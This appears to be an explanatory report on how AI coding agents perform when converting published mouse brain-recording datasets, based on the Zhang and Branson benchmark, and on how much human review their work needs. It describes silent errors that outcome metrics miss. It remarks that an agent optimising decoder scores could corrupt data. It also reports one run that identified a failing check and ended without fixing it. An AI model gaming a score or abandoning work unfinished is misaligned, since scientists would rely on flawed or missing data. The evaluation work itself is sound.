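# Human review and full autonomy for AI agents that reuse scientific data

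## What reusing scientific data involves

Data reuse means using data collected for one study in another analysis, including the conversion, labelling and checking that this requires. For example, a theorist might test a new model of decision-making on recordings another researcher made from mice, or a medical researcher might pool protein measurements from several published experiments. The data itself is now often easy to get. DANDI, a public archive for recordings of brain activity, holds about 885 terabytes in more than 800 datasets, according to *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026). The work after the download is slow, and scientists have started to give it to AI agents. This raises the question of how much of the agents' work a person still has to review.

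### One dataset, from the archive to a new analysis

The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) is a consortium whose members train mice on the same task and record from their brains with the same equipment. On each trial (one repetition of the task), a mouse turns a small wheel in response to something it sees. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* describes recordings from 139 mice, made with 699 insertions of Neuropixels probes, thin silicon devices that pick up many neurons at once. A scientist elsewhere might want to reuse these recordings to find out whether activity in a few brain areas predicts which way the mouse will turn the wheel.

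Reusing scientific data starts with the files. The DANDI Archive's guide for newcomers shows one folder per animal, with file names built from long session codes. For the mouse NYU-39, the processed recordings are in one file and the camera video is in a separate subfolder.

Next, the scientist has to work out what the fields mean. In the consortium's own trial records, a field called "choice" holds −1, 0 or +1. Zhang and Branson (2026) explain in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, a benchmark of AI agents on this kind of work, that +1 is a left choice, −1 a right choice and 0 a trial without a response. Most readers would guess left and right the other way round. The correct meanings can be confirmed in the source code of the consortium's software library, but the scientist has to think to look there.

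Anyone reusing data must also decide which records to keep. Software groups the electrical spikes on each probe into "units", some of which mix the activity of several neurons. The consortium found 621,733 units and, after strict quality tests, kept 75,708 as well-isolated neurons, about one in eight. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* reused these data to infer activity in unrecorded brain areas. It covered eight brain areas in 20 mice, with one session each, and used 21,568 neurons. That is more than 1,000 per session, whereas the strict tests leave about 108 per probe, and most sessions used two probes. The study therefore seems to have kept many units that the consortium's filter would have removed, which may be sensible for its purpose.

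The measurements also run at different rates. Spikes come as a list of times, video as frames, and wheel data as a third stream. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* fixed each trial at 2 seconds and counted spikes in 10-millisecond windows, which gives 200 slots per trial. To use wheel or video measurements alongside the spikes, a scientist must fit them into the same 200 slots by averaging, interpolating or taking the nearest sample. The scientist may also have to derive variables, such as wheel speed from recorded wheel positions, and perhaps group the speeds into a few classes for a simple statistical model. Finally, the scientist must write everything out in the layout that the new analysis program expects, with trials grouped by session and sessions grouped by animal.

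Reusing scientific data takes many steps, none of them intellectually hard, and the information for each is in a different place. De Vries, Siegle and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, interviewed eight scientists who had published papers using the Allen Institute's recordings from mouse visual cortex. Common complaints were slow downloads, unclear preprocessing and a change of file format that broke older software. In most cases a message to the institute's scientists solved the problem, but few small laboratories could sustain that kind of support.

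One of the eight called those recordings the best-documented open dataset he had found, but even they contain unexpected problems. *Differential ripple propagation along the hippocampal longitudinal axis* reports an analysis that had to drop nine of 58 sessions. Six of the nine had no electrodes in the region of interest, one had timestamps that were out of order, and two contained duplicated traces.

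All this effort probably holds reuse down. De Vries and colleagues counted 104 papers and preprints that reuse the Allen recordings. At CRCNS, an older repository that enforces no format, they found that people had reused only 28 of 150 datasets even once. (The Allen data are also far larger and better known, so documentation can't take all the credit.)

### What a shared format settles

Neuroscience has a common file format, Neurodata Without Borders (NWB), that solves part of this problem. *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science* (Rübel, Tritt and colleagues, 2022) describes how a single NWB file can hold raw signals, processed signals, behaviour and stimuli, all on a common clock. The paper identifies the outstanding challenge as the variety of metadata, the information needed to interpret the numbers, rather than the numbers themselves.

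According to NWB's official tutorial, *Annotating Time Intervals*, a trials table needs only a start time and a stop time for each trial. Each laboratory can add other columns, which it names and describes in its own words. The tutorial's example has a "stim" column with readable values such as dog, mountain and desert, but the file would be equally valid if the laboratory had stored 1, 2 and 3 instead.

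Real files contain codes of that sort. *Dataset of human intracranial recordings during famous landmark identification* has an electrode column called "good", in which, according to a table in the article, 1 marks a usable electrode and 0 a removed one. Descriptions can also give little information. In the Allen Institute file that the DANDI guide uses as its example, the session description is "Auto-generated by neuroconv" (a conversion tool), and the experiment description is a link to a web page.

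Some institutions add their own rules. The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics requires a table that defines every value of every event, for instance that a "lick" of 0 means the mouse licked the left water port. NWB's *Release Notes* (2026) also list support for such a "meanings table" in the June 2026 version. This should help with new data if laboratories fill the table in, but it doesn't help with files already in archives.

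De Vries and colleagues report that NWB is criticised both as too restrictive, because a laboratory often needs a dedicated programmer to produce valid files, and as not restrictive enough, because it does not enforce sufficient metadata conventions, especially for behavioural tasks. Both criticisms seem fair, but enforcing more conventions would make valid files even harder to produce.

The same problem occurs outside neuroscience. Hutton and Meyer (2026), in *Omics Data Discovery Agents*, looked at studies that measure thousands of proteins at once. Of 2,442 full-text articles, 1,264 referred to published raw data and 710 to processed quantities, but only 464 had both. The processing settings were scattered across main texts, supplements and code. In one case, a list of 18 proteins missing from the main article was in an archive nested inside the supplementary material.

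### Four kinds of task, and the agents that do them

Converting a dataset, as in the mouse example, is the most self-contained form of the work. Rerunning or reanalysing a study goes further because it produces a scientific result to compare with the published one. Hutton and Meyer, for example, had agents reprocess raw protein data using the settings from the original article. Labelling and mapping records means attaching terms from a shared vocabulary to them, or matching one laboratory's columns to another's. The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics also asks for this, with a standard set of tags for events. A person or program has to check the results of all these jobs.

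A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, writes and runs code, and revises its work over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two general-purpose examples. The user states the goal and gives the agent access to a folder. The agent lists the files, opens the paper, prints the first rows of a table, writes a script, runs it, reads any error messages and tries again until it judges that it has finished. One complete attempt at a task is called a run.

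People understandably expect agents to be good at reusing scientific data, since the materials are text and code, which agents read fast and with apparent attention to details that people skim. Zhang and Branson call data conversion "mundane and bounded", with a well-defined notion of success, in contrast to the creative parts of science. They also call it open-ended, with many decisions under-specified. These descriptions are in slight tension, but both hold because it is much easier to tell when the conversion is finished than whether each choice along the way was right.

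Some uses of scientific data tolerate errors better than others. Magland, Ly and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive*, built a system that inspected 12 datasets and wrote an introductory notebook of code for each. Specialists reviewed the notebooks and found them generally accurate. An introductory notebook can still be useful if it contains a small error, but a converted dataset used in a new analysis may not be.

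### Open choices and wrong ones

Here, a decision is one step of a task that someone can rate separately, such as choosing which neurons to keep. Many decisions have several defensible answers. For example, the Allen Institute recorded some mice at about 31 images per second and others at about 11. Zhang and Branson accept either leaving each recording at its native rate or interpolating everything to 30 per second so that all sessions match. Similarly, *iSTTC*, a paper on estimating the timescales of single neurons, kept only units present for at least 90% of the recording, in line with an earlier study of the same data, but a different threshold would not have been a mistake.

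Other decisions have one right answer. In the IBL's data, a choice of +1 means left. If a scientist reads it as right, every label in the new dataset flips. A model that predicts choice from brain activity will score exactly as well as it would with the correct labels, because swapping the two labels throughout doesn't change how separable they are. The error does its harm later, when someone interprets the neurons' activity. The consortium recorded the left side of the forebrain, which typically represents actions on the animal's right, but with flipped labels the same neurons would appear to represent actions on the left.

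Another of Zhang and Branson's examples is harder to spot. A dataset on licking has fields named R and L, which record the side the task instructed the mouse to lick but could easily be read as the side it licked. The two differ only on trials where the mouse made an error, so a glance at a few rows probably wouldn't reveal the difference. Those trials may be the ones a new study is about.

These are silent errors, mistakes that leave the code running and the output plausible. One is enough to spoil a dataset for some purposes, and Zhang and Branson's scoring scheme has about 26 decisions per dataset. If an agent got each decision right 95% of the time, independently of the rest, only about 26% of its runs would be free of error; at 99%, about 77% would be. Real errors tend to cluster (an agent that misreads one field may well misread its neighbour), so these figures are probably too low.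 Still, an agent can score high on individual decisions and have a low rate of end-to-end success, meaning the share of runs in which every required check or decision is acceptable.

It matters, then, how one judges a run. Outcome-based evaluation looks at properties of the output, such as the number of neurons or the accuracy of a model trained on the data. It is cheap, and it would pass the flipped labels. Process-based evaluation rates each decision that led to the output, often against a reference solution, which is an expert's own solution of the same task. That would catch the flip, but an expert has to do the whole job by hand first, and in ordinary use nobody has done it. (If they had, there would be no need for the agent.)

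### How much a person looks at

Full autonomy, at one end of the range, means people use the agent's output without anyone having examined how the agent made it. A scientist who only checks that a plot of the final result looks reasonable has given the agent full autonomy. Human-in-the-loop review means a person examines the agent's decisions during or after the work and can correct them before anyone uses the output.

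In the lightest form of review, the agent stops at a few agreed checkpoints. It might write down what it takes each field to mean and wait for approval before converting anything, then convert one session and wait again. The reviewer would have a fair chance of catching the flipped choice at the first stop, but a worse chance of noticing that the code later departed from the approved plan. In the heaviest review, a person checks every decision and the code behind it, which takes so much time that it may be quicker to do the conversion oneself. Zhang and Branson recommend something in between, with manual review concentrated on the steps where agents are likely to go wrong, though this depends on knowing which steps those are.

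An automatic checker could point to them. It might be a script with fixed tests or an agent judge, which is an AI agent asked to rate another agent's work, with or without a reference solution. A checker can be measured by its recall, the share of real errors that it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are real errors. Suppose a batch of conversions involves 100 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and the checker flags 20 decisions, including 8 of the wrong ones. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%. A reviewer who reads only the flagged decisions looks at 20 instead of 100, but 12 of those are false alarms, and the reviewer never sees two of the errors. If the checker flagged all 100, it would have perfect recall and 10% precision, but the reviewer would still have to read every decision.

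Both numbers also depend on who decides what counts as an error, which can matter a great deal when several answers are defensible. Hutton and Meyer had this problem with a related task, in which their agents searched 39 articles for datasets. Here precision is the share of the agents' finds that were correct, and recall is the share of the existing datasets that they found. The agents made 91 correct finds and 8 wrong ones and missed 11 datasets, for a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.89. Another 73 finds were ambiguous, mostly supplementary files that might or might not count as processed data. Counting those as wrong lowers precision to 0.53 and leaves recall unchanged.

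## Converting a published dataset from start to finish

Zhang and Branson, of the Janelia Research Campus, converted eight published datasets by hand and then had AI agents convert the same eight without help. They had recorded each of their own choices, so they could compare the agents' work with theirs at each decision as well as at the end. The agents made most decisions acceptably but seldom converted a whole dataset without a mistake.

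### Eight datasets and one target format

All eight datasets are recordings of large numbers of neurons in mice, taken from recent papers whose authors shared both data and code. Two are from the Allen Institute and the IBL, which document their data well but distribute it through specialised software libraries that take time to learn. Zhang and Branson picked the other six from a survey of recent papers. Some laboratories recorded electrical spikes, and others used calcium imaging, in which a microscope picks up light from active neurons. Depending on the experiment, the mice made simple choices with their heads held still, ran through virtual corridors or moved around freely. The files were in NWB, MATLAB or custom Python formats.

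The table names each dataset after its consortium or the first author of its paper. The sizes are those of Zhang and Branson's own conversions. "Motion energy" measures how much the animal moves from one video frame to the next.

| Dataset | Mice | Sessions | Trials | Neurons | Variables to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 37 | 236 | 71,242 | 41,390 | trial outcome, running speed, pupil size, image shown, image change |
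| Lee | 7 | 207 | 8,187 | 69,744 | position |
| Majnik | 6 | 41 | 1,090 | 20,445 | motion energy |
| Sosa | 11 | 152 | 12,216 | 138,000 | position, speed, licking, distance to reward, reward location, reward outcome |
| Chen | 28 | 173 | 90,860 | 69,453 | choice, outcome, early licks, tongue position |
| Hasnain | 14 | 44 | 13,762 | 1,954 | context, outcome, lick direction, tongue velocity, paw velocity, motion energy |
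| IBL | 135 | 441 | 188,740 | 72,417 | expected side of the stimulus, choice, wheel speed, motion energy |
| Zhong | 19 | 89 | 37,728 | 4.1 million | licking, position, running speed, visual stimulus |

The variables in the last column are the targets of a decoder, a statistical model that predicts what an animal is seeing or doing from the activity of its neurons. Zhang and Branson wrote the decoder, and the agents had to convert each dataset into the format it reads. In that format, a trial is a grid with one row per neuron and one column per time step. Each grid comes with two other sets of numbers, the variables the decoder has to predict and context it may use, such as the time of a cue. The agents also received rules for sorting continuous measurements, such as running speed, into a few classes.

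The decoder is deliberately simple because the purpose was to have one ordinary analysis that could use all eight datasets. A more elaborate model might have extracted more from the data. Different sessions record different neurons, so each session *s* has its own matrix *W<sub>s</sub>*, with ten rows and one column per neuron. Multiplying this matrix by *x*, the activity of all the neurons at one moment, gives ten numbers. For each variable, a linear classifier shared by all the sessions makes a prediction from those ten numbers and the context. Training adjusts the matrices and the classifiers together.

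### What the agents received

For each dataset, the agent had the raw data, the original authors' released code, a PDF of the paper, and a text file with the most relevant passages on methods. It had up to 24 hours to work in a container (a sealed-off software environment) with a graphics processor and the usual neuroscience libraries installed. Nobody answered questions or approved steps along the way. The agent had to deliver a conversion script and the converted data.

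In early tests, agents often guessed what a field meant from its name and skipped basic checks, such as whether the number of trials matched the paper. Zhang and Branson therefore wrote a prompt of about 5,400 words that takes the agent through 14 steps. The agent first had to create a worksheet, which it filled in throughout the run. It read the released code, explored the data and read the paper, and noted how many animals, sessions, trials and neurons to expect. Next it had to look for contradictions and record them in a worksheet table, with columns for the code, the data, the paper and how it resolved each one. It could plan the conversion and write the script only after that.

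The agent first converted two sessions and trained the decoder on them, then processed the full dataset. It reviewed its own work twice, once before and once after training the decoder on the full dataset. In the first review, it had to reload some of the original files without its own conversion code and compare individual values with the converted data. If any check failed, it had to fix the script and repeat all the checks in that review.

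Few scientists would write such a prompt for a routine job, so the results show what agents can do with unusually good instructions. Zhang and Branson developed the prompt mostly on the Zhong data, using older versions of Claude Code, before they measured anything.

The first round used Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each agent made three runs per dataset, for 48 runs in all. The median run took 56 minutes for Claude Code and 62 for Codex.

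### Usable files from every run, full marks for few

To score the outcomes, Zhang and Branson's software first checked that the output files existed, that their layout was right, and that the variables and their numbers of classes matched the reference solution. Next, the number of mice had to match exactly, and the numbers of sessions, trials, neurons and time steps per trial had to be within 10%. Finally, the software trained the decoder on the agent's data and compared its accuracy with that of a decoder trained on the reference data. To allow for chance differences in how trials were split between training and testing, Zhang and Branson retrained the reference decoder on 20 random splits and set the pass mark 4.5 standard deviations below its average accuracy. For a typical variable, the pass mark is about 97% of the reference accuracy.

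Only 5 of the 24 Claude Code runs and 6 of the 24 Codex runs passed every metric, although all 48 delivered data in the prescribed format and the decoder trained on every dataset. A scientist who checked only that the pipeline worked would have accepted all 48.

Both agents did best on form. With results pooled across datasets, Claude Code passed 91% of the checks on form, 68% of the comparisons of counts and 57% of the comparisons of decoder accuracy. Codex passed 88%, 74% and 61%. Seven of the 11 full passes were on the Lee and Majnik data, which have only one variable to predict and so the fewest ways to fail. The other four were all three Codex runs on the IBL data and one Claude Code run on the Chen data. Neither agent had a full pass on the remaining four datasets, including the Zhong data, which had been used to develop the prompt.

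Some of these failures were serious. One Codex run on the Hasnain data converted only 12 of the 44 sessions, from half of the mice. On the Zhong data, Codex discarded more than 90% of the neurons in every run. On the IBL data, Claude Code kept roughly seven to eight times as many neurons as the reference, which is about what one would get without the consortium's quality filter.

The counts can also match when the conversion is faulty. On the Sosa data, all 15 of Claude Code's counts agreed with the reference, but the decoder reached the pass mark in only 2 of 18 comparisons. Its accuracy at predicting the mouse's position was 20 to 28% below the reference. The right animals, sessions, trials and neurons were present, so the problem must have been in how the agent processed or aligned the data.

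### Why outcomes can mislead in both directions

Even when a dataset is made for training decoders, a damaged version can score better on decoder accuracy than a good one. In one run on the Allen data, Claude Code averaged the neurons' activity over 750 milliseconds, leaving a single value for each image the mouse saw. This removed much of the change in activity while the mouse was looking. The decoder still beat the reference on four of the five variables, including running speed, where it did 23% better. This may be because averaging removes noise.

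The problem was visible in the number of time steps, which was about 12 per trial instead of 265. But judged by accuracy alone, this run was the best of the six on every variable. An agent told to improve its decoder score could well make the same error, and the prompt told agents to treat low accuracy as a sign of a bug.

Outcome metrics can also penalise a choice that does no harm. In the Majnik data, all three Codex runs expressed one context variable in seconds, where the reference used minutes. The prompt hadn't specified a unit and the choice has no effect on the decoding, but a mechanical comparison of the values finds a difference. (It didn't decide the result in this case, because two of the three runs still passed everything.)

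Missing data is a less trivial case. When the camera lost track of a mouse's tongue or paw, the reference solutions for the Chen and Hasnain data put those moments into an extra class, while the agents left them out. Zhang and Branson describe this as a difference in decision rather than a technical failure, but all 12 runs on these two datasets fail the check on the number of classes. These include the one Chen run that counts as a full pass, so Zhang and Branson seem to have waived the check in the final tally. Without the waiver, Claude Code would have four full passes instead of five.

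The figure of 11 passes out of 48 is therefore rough. Some failed runs may have been good enough to use, and a run that passed could still contain an error that none of the metrics detects.

### Grading each decision

Zhang and Branson broke each conversion down into questions about how the agent loaded the data and divided it into trials, how it processed the neural activity, how it built each of the other variables, and whether its code was efficient. For every question, they wrote down their own decision, the code that carried it out and their reasons. To process the neural activity in the Allen data, for example, they only stacked the neurons from different imaging depths together, because the institute's software had already cleaned the data.

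They then graded the agents' decisions on a five-point scale:

- *Incorrect* means that the decision is wrong.
- *Concerning* means that it isn't strictly wrong but could make the data worse or the code fragile.
- *Ok* means that it is valid but not ideal.
- *Match* means that it agrees with the reference.
- *Better* means that it improves on the reference.

Two time resolutions were acceptable for the Allen data. Keeping the original rate counted as a *match* and interpolating as *ok*, while averaging over 750 milliseconds counted as *incorrect*. The scale allows several good answers, which the outcome metrics mostly do not.

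The eight datasets had 206 questions in total and six runs each, which makes 1,236 decisions. Both authors graded all of them independently. For each question, they saw the six solutions in random order next to the reference, without knowing which agent had produced each one. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a decision was acceptable (*ok* or higher).

The first evaluator found 1,077 of the decisions acceptable and faulted 159, or 12.9%. Claude Code made 94 of the faulted decisions and Codex made 65, though Zhang and Branson consider the two agents' overall performance similar. Most faults were mistakes of scientific interpretation or processing rather than code that didn't work.

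Repeated runs of the same agent often differed. For more than 20% of the questions, an agent's grades varied by at least one step over its three runs, and for about 5% they varied by three steps, the distance between *match* and *incorrect*. One good conversion is therefore limited evidence that the next will be good, even with the same agent, prompt and data.

Agents did not do noticeably better on datasets in the NWB format, or on those supported by a consortium's library, than on custom files. Eight datasets are too few to rule out a modest benefit from either, though.

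### What a 13% fault rate does to a whole run

The 1,236 decisions were spread over 48 runs, with an average of about 26 decisions and 3.3 faults per run. If each decision independently had an 87.1% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all 26 decisions in a run were acceptable would be 0.871<sup>26</sup>, or about 3%, which corresponds to one or two of the 48 runs.

By the same formula, agents would have to get about 97.4% of decisions right for half of all runs to be free of faults. For nine runs in ten to be free of faults, they would have to get 99.6% right, or make roughly one fault in every 250 decisions.

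Real faults cluster, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. Suppose half the runs had a fault rate of 5% and the other half 21%. The average would still be 13%, but about 13% of runs would be free of faults instead of 3%, nearly all of them from the better half. But if every agent gets the same question wrong, no run on that dataset will be free of faults. This happened with the Allen data, where all six runs split up recordings that belonged to the same session.

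Some of the questions concern only the efficiency of the code. A slow loop wastes computing time but doesn't corrupt the data, so Zhang and Branson leave these questions out when they judge whether a whole run succeeded, which raises the share of good runs somewhat. They also count *concerning* decisions as faults, so some of the faulted runs would have been usable for many purposes. Still, they found that agents rarely completed a run in which every decision that affects the data was acceptable.

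### Newer models

Grading by hand is slow, so for later tests Zhang and Branson used two agent judges, which graded each decision with access to the reference solution. The researchers repeated the whole benchmark with Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 in Codex, using a revised version of the long prompt. By the judges' grades, newer models and better prompts both improved performance significantly. Opus 5 with the revised prompt did best, averaging 91% acceptable decisions, but it still made end-to-end errors.

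This 91% is not directly comparable to the 87% from the first round, because the judges are stricter than the human evaluators. Even counting only faults that both judges agreed on, they faulted 298 of the original 1,236 decisions, while the first evaluator faulted 159. By the judges' standard, the first round scores about 76%, so the improvement is probably larger than it looks. At 91%, the rough arithmetic above gives about 9% of runs without a fault, but the true share may well be higher because many of the judges' complaints are false alarms.

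The results on the outcome metrics are less encouraging. The table shows how many of the three runs on each dataset passed every metric. The two older models used the original long prompt, and the two newer models used the revised one.

| Dataset | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majnik | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sosa | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
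| Chen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hasnain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBL | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Zhong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 24) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Of the newer models' 48 runs, 11 passed, the same number as for the older models. This is partly because the metrics are strict. On the Lee data, all six of the newer models' runs failed only because they had far fewer time steps per trial than the reference, between about 65 and 600 instead of 1,800. They passed every other count, every check on form and the test of decoder accuracy. Having fewer time steps may be reasonable for some uses.

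Opus 5 did improve on decoder accuracy, passing 81% of the comparisons, up from 57% for Opus 4.6. It had two full passes on the Sosa data, where both older models had failed. GPT-5.6 did slightly worse than the older GPT model, passing 53% of the comparisons, down from 61%.

After the model upgrade, one agent stopped making some serious errors and the other started making them. With the older models, Codex had discarded most of the neurons in the Zhong data and Claude Code had kept them. With the newer ones, GPT-5.6 kept them and Opus 5 discarded about 96% in two runs out of three. Opus 5 also stopped keeping far too many neurons in the IBL data, but GPT-5.6 made that error twice. GPT-5.6 converted only 12 of the 44 Hasnain sessions in all three runs, a mistake that GPT-5.4 had made once. A scientist would have had to relearn which agent to trust with which dataset after the upgrade.

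One Opus 5 run on the Sosa data produced no converted data. The script worked on the sample, but the full conversion stopped at a consistency check that the agent had written. The agent worked out what was wrong, then ended the session without fixing it. This counts as a complete failure on the benchmark, though a scientist would probably prefer it to a silent error, because someone could use the wrong data without noticing.

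### Prompts, harnesses and official libraries

Zhang and Branson compared the long prompt with a minimal one of about 1,500 words, which describes the task and the output format but leaves out the 14 steps and the worksheet. They also revised the long prompt after seeing where agents went wrong. They had originally told agents to match the processing in the paper. In the revision, they told agents to do so when applicable, and added that a decision different from the expert's is fine if it is equally well justified. Matching the paper can be a mistake because a paper may use neurons selected for one particular analysis, and that selection can be wrong for a new one.

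The revised prompt also defines the task much more explicitly for five of the datasets. For example, it specifies the boundaries between classes, how to divide sessions into trials, or a separate class for moments when the tongue isn't visible. With the revised prompt, all six runs on the Chen data had the right number of classes, whereas none had before, but this is partly because the agents no longer had to guess what Zhang and Branson wanted. The overall gain therefore reflects both better working habits and a clearer assignment. Zhang and Branson also tested the revision on the datasets whose failures had inspired it, so the benefit on a new dataset could be smaller.

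Detailed instructions also increase computing time. Opus 5 in Claude Code took a median of 51 minutes and 19 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with the revised long prompt, compared with 25 minutes and 6.6 million tokens with the revised minimal prompt. The extra half hour hardly matters for a dataset that a laboratory will use for months.

The harness is the software that runs the agent, passing the model's commands to the computer and returning the results. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses made by the companies that train the models. Zhang and Branson also tried Terminus, a general-purpose harness that works through a command line. The change made no significant difference to Opus, but GPT-5.4 did worse. In three of the main GPT-5.4 runs in Terminus, the agent got stuck, either issuing no commands for over a thousand turns or leaving the computer waiting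 for input. Zhang and Branson stopped these runs and scored what the agent had produced. This suggests that at least part of the gap came from difficulty operating the terminal rather than understanding the data.

The last comparison tested whether agents would make fewer mistakes if they read the data with its official software libraries. In the first round, agents often read the raw files directly, even though the libraries were already installed. Zhang and Branson therefore required agents to use the library for the four datasets that had one, and 47 of 48 runs loaded the data through it. Neither the outcomes nor the graded decisions changed significantly, as an agent can load a field called "choice" through a library and still not find out which value means left.

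### Models released since

More capable models have come out since these tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), and in November Anthropic released the model described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Zhang and Branson report no results for either.

The closest related figures come from a comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. Opus 5.5 is a successor to Opus 5, which was in the data-conversion benchmark. These scores can't be translated into a rate of clean conversions, because the test doesn't measure data conversion and the comparison leaves out Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 questions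 and verifies its own work. If that holds for unfamiliar data, it should help a good deal, because the older agents often acted on assumptions they could have checked.

The newest models probably make fewer faults per decision than Opus 5, but it is harder to guess how many more whole runs they get right. Opus 5 did clearly better than Opus 4.6 on graded decisions but had only two more full passes out of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. If a model gets close to 99% of decisions right, though, the share of clean runs should rise steeply, because small gains in accuracy per decision compound over a long run.

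Anyone can now run the test, since Zhang and Branson have published the tasks, the reference solutions and the agents' complete outputs. The containers had internet access, though, so an agent that searched for the dataset's name might now find the answers.

### How far the results carry

The benchmark covers eight datasets from one narrow area of one field. Zhang and Branson acknowledge the small scale and explain that an expert has to study each paper, write the conversion and document every decision. The three runs on each dataset share the same pitfalls, so 24 runs provide less information than 24 separate datasets would. The results are good evidence that agents make subtle mistakes with mouse recordings, but the percentages may not apply to protein measurements or patient records, or even to human brain recordings.

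The same two people wrote the reference solutions, designed the questions and graded the answers. They didn't know which agent they were grading, which prevents favouritism between Claude Code and Codex, but they could still prefer their own way of doing things. The *better* grade and the allowance for equally good alternatives should limit that bias, and the agents did beat the reference on some outcome metrics. Still, an outside expert might have excused some of the 159 faults or found others.

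No independent scientist converted the eight datasets and had the result graded on the same 26 or so questions. The results therefore show how often agents went wrong by an expert's standard, but not whether a typical human would have gone wrong less often. A new graduate student, for example, might also mistake the instructed side for the side the mouse licked.

The conditions were easier than ordinary use in some ways and harder in others. The agents had a carefully tested prompt, the right papers and code, and a precise description of the output, which many users would not provide. But they had to work alone. In a real laboratory, an agent unsure whether to filter the neurons could ask a scientist, who could answer in a sentence. Several of these runs made that decision on their own and lost most of their data as a result.

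## The kinds of error that remain

Zhang and Branson sorted the faulted decisions by cause, and most fell into five categories. Agents kept the wrong data, chose a poor time resolution, mishandled multi-step processing, made false assumptions about what the data meant, or trusted a misleading name.

The examples here come from the first round of tests, in which Claude Code and Codex each ran three times on each dataset. Zhang and Branson chose them as illustrations, so the examples are a poor guide to how common each kind of error is.

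### Keeping the wrong data

In the Zhong experiment, mice ran through virtual corridors with cues that predicted a reward while a microscope recorded their visual cortex. The released files contain every neuron that the imaging software detected, about 4.1 million in the reference solution. Particular analyses in the original study used smaller groups of neurons, but those selections don't belong in a general-purpose dataset. The right step was to keep every neuron, because later users can remove the ones they don't need but can't restore any that are missing.

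All three Claude Code runs did that. Two of them had about 14% more neurons than the reference, which Zhang and Branson graded *ok*. All three Codex runs filtered the neurons, each in a different way. The filters relied mostly on d′, which measures how differently a neuron responds to two things, relative to its ordinary variability.

| Codex run | Neurons kept | Number | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
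| 1 | Those in visual cortex that responded to the corridors and had a high enough d′ | 304,000 | concerning |
| 2 | Those in visual cortex that distinguished rewarded from unrewarded corridors, plus some in the anterior areas that predicted reward | 357,000 | concerning |
| 3 | Selective neurons in the medial and anterior visual areas only | 103,000 | incorrect |

The third run left out the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Anyone studying that area would notice it was missing. It would be easier to overlook that the agent had also removed neurons that can't tell the visual stimuli apart. If a scientist used this version to estimate what share of neurons in the medial areas can tell them apart, the answer would be close to 100%.

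The decoder's accuracy did not indicate a problem. With 2.5% of the neurons, the third run predicted the visual stimulus about 20% more accurately than the reference, and the mouse's position about twice as accurately. Part of this improvement may be circular, since the agent chose neurons for their ability to distinguish stimuli and the decoder then tested them on the same ability. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 later kept every neuron in one of its runs and still more than doubled the reference's accuracy on position.

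The original prompt told agents to match the paper's processing, which partly excuses Codex's error. But Opus 5 still discarded most of the neurons in two runs after Zhang and Branson had softened that instruction.

On the IBL data, the agents' habits had the opposite result. Codex applied the consortium's quality filter, which is sensible for almost any analysis, while Claude Code apparently didn't. So neither "keep everything" nor "filter as the paper did" works as a general rule. An agent has to work out why the original scientists removed data, especially whether the recordings were bad or just irrelevant to one question.

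### Choosing the time resolution

The Allen Institute's two kinds of microscope took about 31 and 11 images per second. Zhang and Branson accepted either those original rates or interpolation to 30. In the experiment, each picture appeared on a screen for 250 milliseconds, followed by 500 milliseconds of grey.

The six runs produced four different answers. One Claude Code run and two Codex runs interpolated to 30 per second. Another Claude Code run kept the original rates, and the third averaged everything over 750 milliseconds. The remaining Codex run added up the activity in windows of 100 milliseconds.

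Averaging over 750 milliseconds turns about 23 measurements from the faster microscope, or about eight from the slower one, into a single number. A scientist could no longer tell whether a neuron responded when the picture appeared or when it vanished. The original files still contain that information, but someone who downloads only the converted dataset cannot recover it. By contrast, a scientist who wanted one number per picture could easily compute it from any of the four acceptable versions.

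The problem with the 100-millisecond windows is more subtle. Suppose a neuron has a steady activity of 1 in every image. The slower microscope takes 11 images a second, which go into ten windows, so nine windows get one image each and the tenth gets two. When the values in each window are added up, the neuron seems to double its activity about once a second, though nothing has changed. On the faster microscope, each window gets three or four images, so the same neuron would seem about three times as active. Averaging the values in each window instead of adding them would have avoided both problems.

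The mistake is understandable, because summing is the usual choice for spike counts and this run used estimated neural events instead of raw brightness. Zhang and Branson graded it *concerning*, not *incorrect*. It would do the most harm in a study that compared how active neurons were on the two microscopes. A difference of this kind barely affects the benchmark's decoder, which fits a separate matrix for each session and can rescale the numbers. This run scored higher than the two acceptable Codex runs on all five variables, though it also included more of the recordings.

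### Processing that takes several steps

The agent has to build some variables because they aren't in the files in usable form. In the Majnik data, a camera filmed the mouse at 30 frames a second, with each frame triggered by a microscope image. The agent had to match the amount of movement in each frame to the neural activity at that moment. In some sessions, the camera dropped a few frames, so there were fewer movement values than microscope images. According to the dataset's README, either the file of timestamps or the file of intervals between frames can be used to locate the gaps. The right step was to find the gaps and fill them by interpolation.

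All three Codex runs and one Claude Code run did this. The other two Claude Code runs assumed that the movement values were evenly spaced and stretched them to the required length. An invented example with ten frames shows what goes wrong. The true amount of movement in each frame equals the frame number, and the camera misses frame 3.

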